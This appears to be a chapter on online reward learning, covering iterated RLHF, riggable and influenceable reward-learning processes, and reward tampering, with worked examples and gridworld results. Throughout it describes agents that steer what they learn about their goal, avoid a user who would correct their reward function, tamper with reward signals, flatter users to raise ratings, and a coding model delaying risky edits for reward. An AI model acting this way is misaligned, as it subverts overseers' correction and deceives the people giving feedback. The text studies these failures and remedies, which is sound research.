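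Collecting a much larger dataset at the start would help less than one might expect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the achievable improvement grows with the number of comparisons $M$ and the distance $K$ that the policy may move, measured by KL divergence:

$$\text{improvement}\;\sim\;\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

If the policy may move as far as is useful, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the improvement by only about 41 percent. Moving further than $\log M$ supports adds no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of three sizes, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. Their theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without any information about the rewards, so it does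 not cover the obvious alternative of training a policy and collecting the next comparisons from its responses.

### Refreshing the reward model

Christiano and colleagues had already found that it mattered whether comparisons continued throughout training. The agent that played endless rallies in Pong had learned only from clips of an untrained policy, so its reward model had no data on the situations that a better player reaches. When comparisons continued throughout training, the researchers asked for many early on and fewer later, roughly halving the rate each time the amount of training doubled. This gave the agent a reasonable reward model from the start and left some comparisons for the new situations it reached.

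Bai and colleagues applied the idea to language models. About once a week, they gave crowdworkers their best policies and collected new comparisons of the responses. They trained new reward models on both the old and new comparisons, then used those reward models to train new policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses less varied, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

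To check whether more data alone explained the gain, they trained two policies using reward models that had learned from about the same number of comparisons. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the early models. The other learned from about 15,000 of these, 15,000 from an intermediate stage and 15,000 from the refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number, though the test covered only helpfulness.

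Repeated rounds soon became common. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the developers of Meta's Llama 2 also worked on a roughly weekly schedule. They began with 1.5 million publicly available comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) explains that new data helps explore more possible responses and keeps the reward model from having to judge unfamiliar ones.

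In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated refreshing of the reward model over four rounds of training a small language model, which they scored with a separate, larger reward model. After one round, a policy that had moved far enough from its starting point scored below zero. After four rounds, policies at the same distance scored above zero with every refreshing method they compared. Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round, rather than only the latest, worked best. The gains were small after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

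The starting point for each new policy also made a large difference. Retraining the original model against each new reward model was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover. With one such method, the average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had fresh data, because prolonged training had made the policy's responses so uniform that it had little left to learn from. An agent that learns during use cannot easily return to its original model, because it would lose everything else it had learned.

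Those experiments used a policy with only 410 million parameters and a judge whose preferences never changed. Larger reward models did better, so the exact results may not carry over to current systems. Learning from a judge with fixed preferences was also probably easier than learning from people would be.

### Two learners that chase each other

In supervised learning, one learner adjusts to fixed data. Online objective learning has at least two learners, a reward model and a policy. The reward model determines which behaviour the policy learns, and that behaviour determines which examples the reward model gets.

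Suppose a user is happiest with five hours of exercise a week and the assistant has scheduled three. The user asks for more, and a reward model fitted only to the latest feedback learns to score every extra hour as an improvement. If the policy can change the schedule by four hours before the user gives feedback again, it raises the total to seven. The user complains, the reward model learns that fewer hours are better, and the policy cuts the schedule back to three. The schedule can swing between three and seven indefinitely, even though the reward model and the policy each respond correctly to the information they have.

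The swings stop if the reward model updates faster than the policy. If a new report arrives after each one-hour change, the schedule goes from three hours to four to five and stays there. The reward model needs to be accurate only near the current behaviour, because the policy changes little between corrections. Keeping the old reports also helps, because a reward model trained on both "more" at three hours and "less" at seven should favour something in between.

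But the reward model can also change too quickly. People's reports are noisy, and a policy may need thousands of trials to learn which actions a reward function scores highly. If one bad night's sleep changed the weights, the assistant would start on a new objective before it had learned to pursue the last one. The other solution is to keep the reward model still long enough to give the policy an almost fixed target. Lee and colleagues did this by collecting comparisons at regular intervals and updating the policy many times in between.

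In either case, one learner needs time to adjust to the other. The beginning of training needs particular care because a policy can settle into bad behavior when the reward model has learned almost nothing. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model to an initial set of comparisons before the agent started learning.

For language models, cost also influences the timing. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) collects a large batch of comparisons between policy updates, instead of updating after each one, because updating a language model is expensive. The result is a range of schedules:

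| System | When the policy changes | When the reward function changes |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Throughout one training stage | Fixed during that stage |
| Bai and colleagues | About once a week | About once a week |
| Lee and colleagues | Continually | At set intervals |
| Christiano and colleagues | Continually | Continually, with fewer new comparisons over time |
| Cursor's Composer | As often as every five hours | When an engineer rewrites the rule |

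### Training that continues during use

Cursor, which retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions, comes closest to dropping the assumption that training ends before use. The data come from real requests to a recent version of the model, so they do not become outdated as InstructGPT's did. Using real requests also goes further than Anthropic's weekly rounds, which relied on crowdworkers.

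Collecting more data under the same rule would not have stopped Composer from putting off risky edits, because the rule rewarded the delay. The engineers noticed the delay from the rate of edits, which was not part of the reward. A system that trains during use needs this kind of continuing evaluation, because a test it passed in January may be weak evidence about the version running in March, and a score the system is trained to raise is a poor measure of whether it has improved.

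Repeated batches can approximate online objective learning well if little changes between them. A weekly refresh may be enough for general questions of tone and helpfulness, where the policy improves slowly and millions of users want similar things, but it can't respond to a change in one user's circumstances until the next refresh. Bai and colleagues call their use of "online" unconventional because they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing to train the same one. The reward function still stayed fixed while each model trained.

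### The case for a separate reward function

Batches also let people examine the reward model before a policy learns from it. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue for separating the reward model and the policy even further. Traditional inverse reinforcement learning tests each candidate reward function by training a policy on it, so the two adapt to each other. If the policy fails to explore some region, the reward function never learns to reward it. The resulting reward function is also hard to reuse with a different agent. Malomgré and Simoens call this "Alignment Waste".

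One alternative learns a reward function from records of expert behaviour without running an agent. The learned function gives higher scores to situations that resemble those in the records, and a second function, which people can adjust, converts the scores into rewards. To fix a fault, an engineer can change the second function or add examples of situations that should score badly.

They also propose an inspection cycle. Some programs search for situations where the reward is too high, while others look for areas that the data do not cover. Experts review the likely faults, and each repair must pass a new round of attacks and a set of tests on known good behaviour before a person approves it. In a toy three-dimensional world, a reward function learned from a few expert examples wrongly gave one place a high reward, and the cycle found and corrected the mistake.

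This is clearly attractive for the fitness assistant. A trainer who could see that the reward function ignored knee pain could fix it before anyone got hurt, whereas an assistant that learned only from consequences would learn this only after an injury. The criticism of current methods is less convincing for InstructGPT, which already has a separate reward model that engineers can test. It is more convincing for methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model.

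The proposal is at an early stage, and results from a toy world are weak evidence that it would work for a language model. Resembling an expert is also different from doing well, so a good plan that no expert had tried might score badly. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that editing a deep network can damage other things it has learned. The failed recoveries in experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest that repairing a reward function does not by itself change a policy that has already learned from the faulty one.

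Their cycle also learns from the consequences of actions, since it uses the behaviour of deployed agents to find faults. It differs from online objective learning mainly in that a person approves each change to the reward function. The delay this causes may well be worth accepting for a system that could do serious harm.

### An example in which learning first fails

A theoretical result from August 2026 seems at first to count against any such separation. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) constructs a problem on which every method fails if it learns from data which responses are good or bad, then uses the learned labels to choose a response to a new prompt.

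To illustrate the construction, suppose there are 101 exercise plans, numbered from easiest to hardest. Each user can manage every plan up to some level and none above it, and that level is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. For a new user, an existing model suggests the hardest plan that user can manage and the next one up. The task is to pick the manageable one.

A method that does its learning first must label all 101 plans as good or bad for this user before it sees the two suggestions, and it has no data about the user. Suppose it labels plans 1 to 50 as good and the rest as bad. It can then tell the two suggestions apart only if they are plans 50 and 51. Otherwise they have the same label and it has to guess. Whatever labels it chooses, it is right at most 50.5 percent of the time, whereas picking the easier suggestion is right every time.

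The successful rule needs samples at the time of use. For each new prompt, the learner sees a pool of responses from the existing model, each with at least some minimum chance of being good. If that chance is 20 percent, a pool of 24 is at least 99 percent likely to contain a good response. The learner gets no labels for the new pool and no feedback on its choice.

Hanneke and colleagues also give a general method for problems of this type. It trains on pools of responses with every good one marked, and learns to pick the better response from a pair. For a new prompt, it compares every pair in the pool and returns the response with the most wins. They prove that learning is possible exactly when there is a limit to the number of separate pairs over which the candidate reward functions can disagree in every combination.

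Like the methods that fail, this one finishes learning before it is used. It succeeds because it compares the available responses instead of deciding in advance whether each possible response is good. The result therefore supports learning comparisons, but it isn't evidence that an agent has to learn from the consequences of its actions.

The proof of failure also covers only rewards of 0 or 1, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open what happens when the learned reward can take other values. In the exercise example, a score that fell steadily with difficulty would always favour the easier plan. Most reward models for language models give graded scores like this, as does the one Malomgré and Simoens propose, so the example does not show that these models would fail. The practical evidence against fixed reward models comes from the experiments in which policies moved beyond the data. The remedy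 that worked in those experiments was new feedback on what the policies had begun to do.

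## Agents that can steer what they learn about their goal

New feedback can correct a reward function when a policy moves beyond the old data. But an agent that learns its goal while acting also affects that feedback, so it may be able to influence the goal. Armstrong and colleagues worked out what such an agent would do if it maximised its score as well as it could. In some of their examples it refuses to ask about its goal, and in others it gives up reward to hear an answer it could already predict.

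### Scoring a policy by the goal it leads to

Armstrong and colleagues define the value of a policy $\pi$ as its expected score under whichever reward function the agent ends up with. This is the expected score of a complete history $h$, as given earlier, averaged over the histories that the policy could produce:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

The history determines both how likely each reward function is and how high a score that function gives. The agent can therefore increase the formula's value either by doing better at a goal or by making an easier goal more likely.

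Dewey's value learners follow the same rule. Its advantage is that they can gain from being corrected, whereas an agent that judged its plans by its current estimate of the goal would have a reason to avoid correction. Arbital, a reference site, gives the example of a delivery robot that takes a detour to avoid a customer who might change the address. Under the formula above, the corrected address is the one that counts, so the robot gains by learning it.

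### The child and the parents

The main example in the paper is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The answer settles the matter completely. The child will score 10 if the goal turns out to be banking and 1 if it turns out to be medicine, because the banker's reward function is easier to satisfy. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what the child believes about the parents:

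| The child's belief | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | 10 | 1 |

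If the parents agree, the child discovers something that was already true, and it makes no difference which parent the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this uninfluenceable. To define the term, they use the idea of an environment $\mu$, a full description of how the world would respond to anything the agent did. A process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, and

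$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu \eta(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Here $\eta$ makes banking the goal in environments where both parents would say "banker", and medicine the goal where both would say "doctor". The goal can still depend on the environment, but not on what the agent does. This dependence on the environment could spare designers the contingency plan described by Marklund and colleagues.

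If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable. A process is unriggable if, from any point in the run, the average reward function that the agent will end up with is the same for every policy. In symbols, for every partial history $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\,e(h),\qquad e(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

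does not depend on $\pi$. The term $e(h)$ is a blend of reward functions, such as half banker and half doctor.

The condition resembles a basic rule of probability, that nobody can expect evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates it with a tossed coin that the agent has not seen, where heads means one goal and tails another. Looking at the coin would make the agent certain of one goal, but each is equally likely, so on average its beliefs stay at even odds, just as they would if it did not look. If the agent can turn the coin over, however, it can make heads certain, so the process is riggable.

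### Unriggable but still influenceable

If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, asking either parent gives a 50 percent chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues show by contradiction that it is still influenceable.

Suppose a suitable rule $\eta$ existed. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" could be in an environment where both parents would say "banker" or in one where only the mother would. The answer makes the child certain that the goal is banking. An average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both are 1, so $\eta$ must make banking certain in both environments.

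Now suppose the child asks the father and hears "doctor". The mother would have said either "doctor" or "banker". The child is certain that the goal is medicine, so $\eta$ must make medicine certain in both of these environments. But $\eta$ would then have to make both banking and medicine certain in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", which no rule can do.

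In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests an analogy with treatment effects in statistics. A drug may help some patients and harm others yet make no difference on average. An unriggable process is like a drug with no average effect, and an uninfluenceable one is like a drug with no effect on any patient. When the parents disagree, asking the father instead of the mother always changes the child's career, but the change is as likely to be towards banking as away from it.

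Effects that cancel out on average can still be very useful to an agent. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which side the agent plays in a chess game. On heads, it plays white and its goal is for white to win. On tails, it plays black and its goal is for white not to win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two goals but not the sides.

The goal has a 50 percent chance of being a win for white with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that makes the swap gets the opposite of the goal its designers intended, so it can score by losing, which is much easier than winning. If it would win half its games by trying and could lose nearly all of them on purpose, the swap would nearly double its expected score. The agent can't change how likely each goal is in an unriggable process, but it can still change which goal it has in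 which circumstances.

*Rigged reward learning* points out that an agent's incentive to learn its goal is also an incentive to randomise it. Suppose the child has to train for one career, and the training counts only if it matches the final goal. If banking and medicine are equally likely to be that goal, training for banking is worth 5 on average. Finding out the goal first raises this to 5.5, because the child can then earn 1 when the goal is medicine. If the child could instead set its goal by tossing a coin, that would also be worth 5.5.

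The post *Reward function learning* gives an example of how this could happen by accident. A household robot can ask either an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash, and the first answer settles its goal. The infant answers at random. If the adult is equally likely to give either answer, the process is unriggable, and the robot has no reason to prefer asking the adult.

### A loss under every possible goal

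Riggable processes can produce stranger behaviour. Return to the child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother now costs 1 point whichever career turns out to be the goal:

| Choice | Score if the goal is banking | Score if the goal is medicine | Goal the child ends up with | Score the child receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
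| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point under both reward functions. But the child asks the mother, because her answer gives the child the easier goal, and scores 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means following a policy when another is guaranteed to score higher under every reward function the agent could end up with.

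In *Reward function learning*, a household robot makes a similar sacrifice to give itself credit for something it has already done. Cooking two pizzas earns a total reward of 1 if the robot's goal is cooking and 0 if its goal is washing. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.05 under either goal. The two goals are equally likely at the start, but the robot can set the goal by pushing a lever.

The robot's best policy is to cook the pizzas, then walk to the lever and set the goal to cooking, for a score of 0.8. The walk only serves to make the cooking count in full. If the robot stopped straight after cooking, it would score higher under either goal, with 0.95 instead of 0.8 for cooking and −0.05 instead of −0.2 for washing. But the two goals would still be equally likely, so its expected score would be only 0.45.

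### What the theorems establish

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Averaging the definition of an uninfluenceable process over everything that could happen after a partial history $h_m$ gives

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\,P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu \eta(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_m)$$

The policy $\pi$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so it cannot affect the average.

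The converse is true only in a looser sense. For every unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process predicts the same observations and has the same blend $e(h)$ for every complete history. The two may need different sets of environments, but they give every policy the same value, so they lead to the same behaviour.

For the child with four equally likely pairs of answers, the replacement assigns these reward functions, where $R_B$ is the banker function and $R_D$ the doctor function:

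| What the parents would say | Reward function in the replacement |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ |
| One of each | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ |
| Both "doctor" | $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ |

If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the first two rows are equally likely, and their average is $R_B$, as before. But the individual goals are odd, since the child's goal includes doing badly as a doctor when both parents favour banking.

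*Learning and manipulating learning* adds that the replacement may need impossible environments. In the chess example, it needs environments in which the agent's decision to swap the goals changes how the coin lands. The theorem therefore doesn't make the chess agent any safer, because the agent would still lose on purpose under the replacement.

A follow-up post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, gives a practical reason to distrust processes that are unriggable but influenceable. They depend on a coincidence that new information will probably destroy. Suppose the child reads the mother's diary and now thinks she is 80 percent likely to say "banker", while still thinking the father is 50 percent likely to say it. Asking the mother is then worth 8.2 and asking the father 5.5, so the process has become riggable. If both answers had a common cause, such as an earlier agreement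 between the parents, the diary would change the child's expectations of both parents equally.

The other two theorems concern sacrifice. If a process is unriggable, the policy with the highest value never sacrifices reward with certainty. Suppose a policy did, so that another policy always beat it under every reward function. Each reward function would then have a threshold that the better policy always exceeds and the worse one never reaches. A weighted average of reward functions is given the same weighted average of their thresholds. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average reward function, and therefore to the same average threshold. The better policy scores above that threshold on average and the worse one below it, so the worse policy can't have the highest value.

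For riggable processes, the result involves relabelling, which keeps the learning rule but replaces the candidate reward functions with others. Write $\rho$ for the process, $\sigma$ for a relabelling that preserves blends, and $\pi^{\sigma\circ\rho}$ for the best policy after relabelling. Then

$$\rho\text{ is riggable}\iff\text{for some }\sigma,\ \pi^{\sigma\circ\rho}\text{ sacrifices reward with certainty}$$

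The penalty for asking the mother is a relabelling of this kind. Without the penalty, the child still steers the outcome but gives nothing up. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a riggable process would cause such a loss under some set of goals, which may not be the goals the designers have in mind.

### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a small gridworld, a simulated room divided into squares. The agent starts one square from the father and two from the mother. Money lies on one side of the agent, worth 10 under the banker function, and a stethoscope lies on the other, worth 1 under the doctor function. Each turn carries a penalty of 0.1, and the episode ends when the agent takes either object. The two goals are equally likely until the agent reaches a parent.

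A standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it reached. Armstrong and colleagues compared it with a counterfactual agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say, whether or not the agent asked her. They judged the results using the mother's answer as the true goal. Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. The researchers ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up.

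| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its score as it counts it | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any of the four pairs, equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
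| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent learns nothing new from her answer, but banking becomes its goal only once it hears her say so. It therefore spends four turns walking to her and back, which is worse under both reward functions than skipping the trip, as the counterfactual agent can.

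When both parents will say "doctor", asking either of them would leave the standard agent with a goal worth at most 1. If it avoids them, the odds stay even and the money counts for 5, half its full value. The agent therefore takes the money and scores 4.9 by its own count, but it earns nothing towards the true goal and loses 0.1 for the turn.

When all four pairs are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. The parents disagree half the time, and in those cases the agent takes the wrong object and its true score is −0.3. When they agree, its true score averages 5.2, so its overall average is 2.45.

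That last result depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer were the true goal, the standard agent would earn 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The experiment gives no reason to trust one parent over the other, but it illustrates how an agent can replace the source its designers intended with a more convenient one.

The scores follow from arithmetic, so the experiments add little evidence for the theory. The more interesting result is that such a simple learner found these strategies. It had only 36 situations to consider and no model of its parents' motives. It took a random action a tenth of the time, and the actions that led to more reward became more likely.

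### Counterfactual learning and its price

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain using an envelope that contains the agent's reward function. If someone wrote the reward function an hour ago, the agent can only discover what it is. If someone will write it in an hour, the agent could put its own in the envelope instead. The remedy is to tell the agent to maximise the reward function that someone would have written if the designers had not turned the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but this gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

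The same approach can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$, such as walking to the mother. In each environment, the goal is whatever the original process would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy:

$$\eta(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

The agent's real policy does not appear in this formula, so the agent can't affect the goal.

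The drawback is that the agent has to estimate what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. This is easy in a gridworld with four possible environments, but for a real person it requires a good model of how the person would have thought and acted. The designers also have to choose the default policy. In the comments on *Reward function learning*, the author suggests using the policy of an agent that learns but does not try to maximise anything, and acknowledges that such an agent is hard to define.

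A default policy can also exclude changes that people would welcome. Suppose the fitness user tries swimming only because the assistant suggests it, and comes to love it. If the goal is what the user would have wanted without the assistant, it may never include swimming. The assistant would treat the user's complaints only as evidence about what the user would have wanted in its absence.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic method, which adjusts the reward function after each action so that no action changes the average goal. Suppose the fitness assistant keeps the steps function by default, but can ask a question that is equally likely to lead to the steps function or the sleep function. The method adds half the steps function and subtracts half the sleep function after either answer. If the answer is "sleep", the result is an even blend of the two. If the answer is "steps",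 the result is one and a half times the steps function minus half the sleep function. The adjusted learning process is unriggable, but no one would want it, because after a "steps" answer the assistant would gain by making the user sleep badly.

The paper concedes that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it at run time. Designers who want to prevent rigging therefore have to specify much of the goal beforehand. For example, if the goal is whatever a parent would say when asked, they have to define "parent" and "asking" so that the agent cannot satisfy the definitions in an unintended way. This gives up part of the advantage of online learning, which is meant to let designers leave more of the goal open.

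### What an uninfluenceable process can still get wrong

A process can be uninfluenceable and still teach a bad goal. *Reward function learning* points out that "learn what the adult wants, and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable. A rule that always consults the infant and one that never learns anything are also uninfluenceable.

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* thinks this line of mathematics is most likely a dead end. The commenter gives the example of an agent rewarded for making its teacher smile. The agent cannot influence its fixed reward function, but it has a strong incentive to influence the teacher, perhaps with drugs. The commenter would prefer models that represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

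The example is correct, but "dead end" seems too strong. The definition rules out one failure, in which the agent steers its learning towards an easier goal, and designers need further protection against others. Tolerating some rigging may also be sensible. According to *Reward function learning*, human feedback is generally riggable because the agent's actions affect it, and a little rigging might be acceptable in exchange for other benefits. The post suggests research on how to measure and limit it. Armstrong and colleagues likewise leave open whether a process could be almost unriggable but easier to specify and to modify during use.

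Assistance games seem to avoid rigging altogether, because the true reward function is fixed from the start and the robot only updates its beliefs about it. Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, makes this argument in an exchange that appears in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. Shah attributes rigging to designs that combine an estimator, which updates the goal by a fixed rule, with a controller, which maximises the result. If the controller learns facts that the estimator lacks, it can use them to push the estimator towards an easy goal. In an assistance game, the robot uses the same set of beliefs to estimate the reward and to choose its actions.

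The post's reply is that starting with probabilities and updating them is not enough to prevent rigging. An agent could begin with even odds on whether people want cake or death, then update to whatever its programmer says. If death is easier to provide, the agent has an incentive to make the programmer say "death". According to the post, an agent with a fixed goal can behave in much the same way. If a medical system earns reward for beneficial operations only when patients consent, it has a reason to talk them into consenting.

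By the end of the exchange, the two sides largely agree. Shah claims only that the best policy for an assistance game will not rig its learning relative to the game's own assumptions, and accepts that those assumptions might be bad. The post accepts that there is no rigging if the agent is learning about something it cannot influence. So if their model of the human is wrong, assistance games prevent rigging in theory but not in practice. For example, a real user's answers might depend on how the robot phrases its questions. If the model treats those answers as reports of a fixed wish, the robot may steer the user while following Bayes' rule perfectly.

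### Whether current training produces this behaviour

Many agents that learn from continuing feedback do not compute value as the theory assumes. For example, the online experiments in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) update the reward model periodically, as Lee and colleagues did. Between updates, the algorithm treats the current reward function as the goal and gives the policy no credit for behaviour that will make the next one easier to satisfy.

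Such systems can still perform badly, but often for simpler reasons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the true performance of agents trained this way fell after some new comparisons and rose again after others. In one gridworld, the agent was supposed to water tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons, the data included many pairs in which visiting more tomato squares was better, so the reward model learned to reward every entry to such a square, although only the first visit watered the tomato. The agent then stayed at a single tomato. This happened because the reward model generalized wrongly from the data, although it could look as if the agent had steered the model towards an easy goal.

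Whether an agent learns to steer what it learns about its goal also depends on the algorithm. *Reward function learning* explains that Q-learning cannot in general learn the value of a riggable process, because it credits each action with the reward at that moment. When the household robot cooks the pizzas, its two possible goals are still equally likely, so cooking earns only half credit. Pushing the lever later does not change the reward that Q-learning has already counted. A method that scores whole episodes would count the cooking in full, so it could learn to push the lever. Q-learning worked in the experiment with the two parents because the rewards under the two goals differed only on the final step.

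The risk is therefore probably greater when developers score an entire episode by a goal that becomes clear during it. Suppose a judge scores each conversation with a chatbot by how well the chatbot met the user's final request. This scoring rule is close to the value formula. If some requests are easier to meet than others, training would favour questions and suggestions that lead users to make the easier requests, even if neither the developers nor the chatbot intended this.

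Even then, training might not find the best policy. The post *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward does not automatically become a trained agent's goal. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy hold only under certain conditions, and an agent that never tries a way of rigging its learning will not receive the reward for it. Some trained agents may therefore not behave as the theory predicts, but rigging is more likely where the opportunities are easy to find by chance, as they were for the agents in the gridworld.

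Later research extends the idea to people whose own goals change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares what happens under each policy with what would happen if the system did nothing. A person's reward function is uninfluenceable if every policy leaves the probabilities for its development over time, $\xi^\theta$, the same as under inaction:

$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\pi$$

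It also gives a rough definition of an incentive to influence someone towards a particular reward function. The incentive exists if that function ends up the most likely one under an optimal policy but not under inaction. This is easy to check but can miss large effects. With two possible reward functions, raising the probability of one from 5 to 45 percent would not meet the definition, but raising it from 49 to 51 percent would.

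*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* considers several agents that learn from and affect the same people. It shows that if an agent can manipulate someone arbitrarily, that person's behaviour reveals nothing about their reward function.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a remedy in which the agent asks for approval of one action while carrying out another, chosen independently. This does not require the agent to imagine a world without itself. Even if the action it carries out distorts the feedback, the distortion does not specifically favour that action. They prove that this removes the incentive to tamper for a natural class of distortions. A distortion that depended on which action the agent was asking about could still favour some actions over others.

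## Influence on the people and signals that supply feedback

Designers treat a user's rating as a measurement of how well the agent did. Once training favours whatever raises the rating, the rating is also a target, and the agent can hit it without doing better work. The fitness assistant has several ways to get a higher score on Sunday without giving its user a better week:

- It can alter the reward mechanism, for instance by editing the file that stores its weights so that each step counts ten times.
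- It can alter the data that the mechanism learns from, by asking for a rating straight after the user's best run and not asking after a bad week.
- It can alter the person, by flattering the user or persuading them to expect less.

Composer's invalid tool calls altered the data. Flattery is harder to detect than a missing example or an edited file because the user really feels satisfied.

### Tracing the incentives

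*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies these incentives with causal influence diagrams. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards and circles everything else, and arrows show what can affect what. An agent has a reason to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. The diagram must then contain a path of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward.

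In a causal diagram of an agent whose reward function people can correct, one path from the agent's actions to its reward runs through the state of the world, where the agent does its useful work. Another runs through the reward function itself. Without this second path, the agent has no reason to interfere with the reward function, but the path's presence doesn't prove that the agent would gain by interfering.

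The main example is a gridworld where the designers want diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. Suppose the reward function starts out reversed, giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user stands on the agent's route and corrects the function if the agent passes. Elsewhere, two squares let the agent flip the signs itself. An ordinary agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, makes both rewards +1 and brings all the rocks and diamonds to the goal area.

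### Judging plans by the present reward function

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's work in 2007, is current-reward optimisation. The agent judges every future by the reward function it has now. At time $k$ it maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the setting of the reward function at that time. Flipping the sign for diamonds now gains the agent nothing, because the present function still counts diamonds as bad.

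The difficulty is that the agent's later actions will follow its later reward function. An agent that foresees this has a reason to protect the function it has. An agent that ignores it plans as though its present goal will last forever, even though it won't. With one diamond and two rocks in the grid, the results are as follows, once the agent has moved everything it wants to move:

| How the agent plans | What it does | Its own score per step | True reward per step |
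|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both signs to +1 and brings in everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its present function and foresees changes | Avoids the user and brings in the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its present function and ignores changes | Passes the user and then brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that foresees changes to its reward function does worst here, because it protects a mistaken one. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. They also think some familiar algorithms may already match one design or the other, with Q-learning tending to ignore future changes.

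The agent that ignores changes does well partly because the user is standing on its path. It neither avoids nor seeks correction, so if reaching the user required a detour, it would keep collecting rocks. It can also waste effort by carrying rocks into the goal area and then removing them after the correction.

The loss is larger when early choices last. Suppose the fitness assistant must buy a ten-week pass for either dawn runs or lunchtime walks, and can predict that the user will triple the weight on sleep after the first week. Under the current weights, runs score 120 over the ten weeks and walks score 108, so it buys the running pass. In each of the remaining nine weeks, runs score 24 and walks would have scored 26.8, for a total loss of 25.2 points that the assistant could have foreseen.

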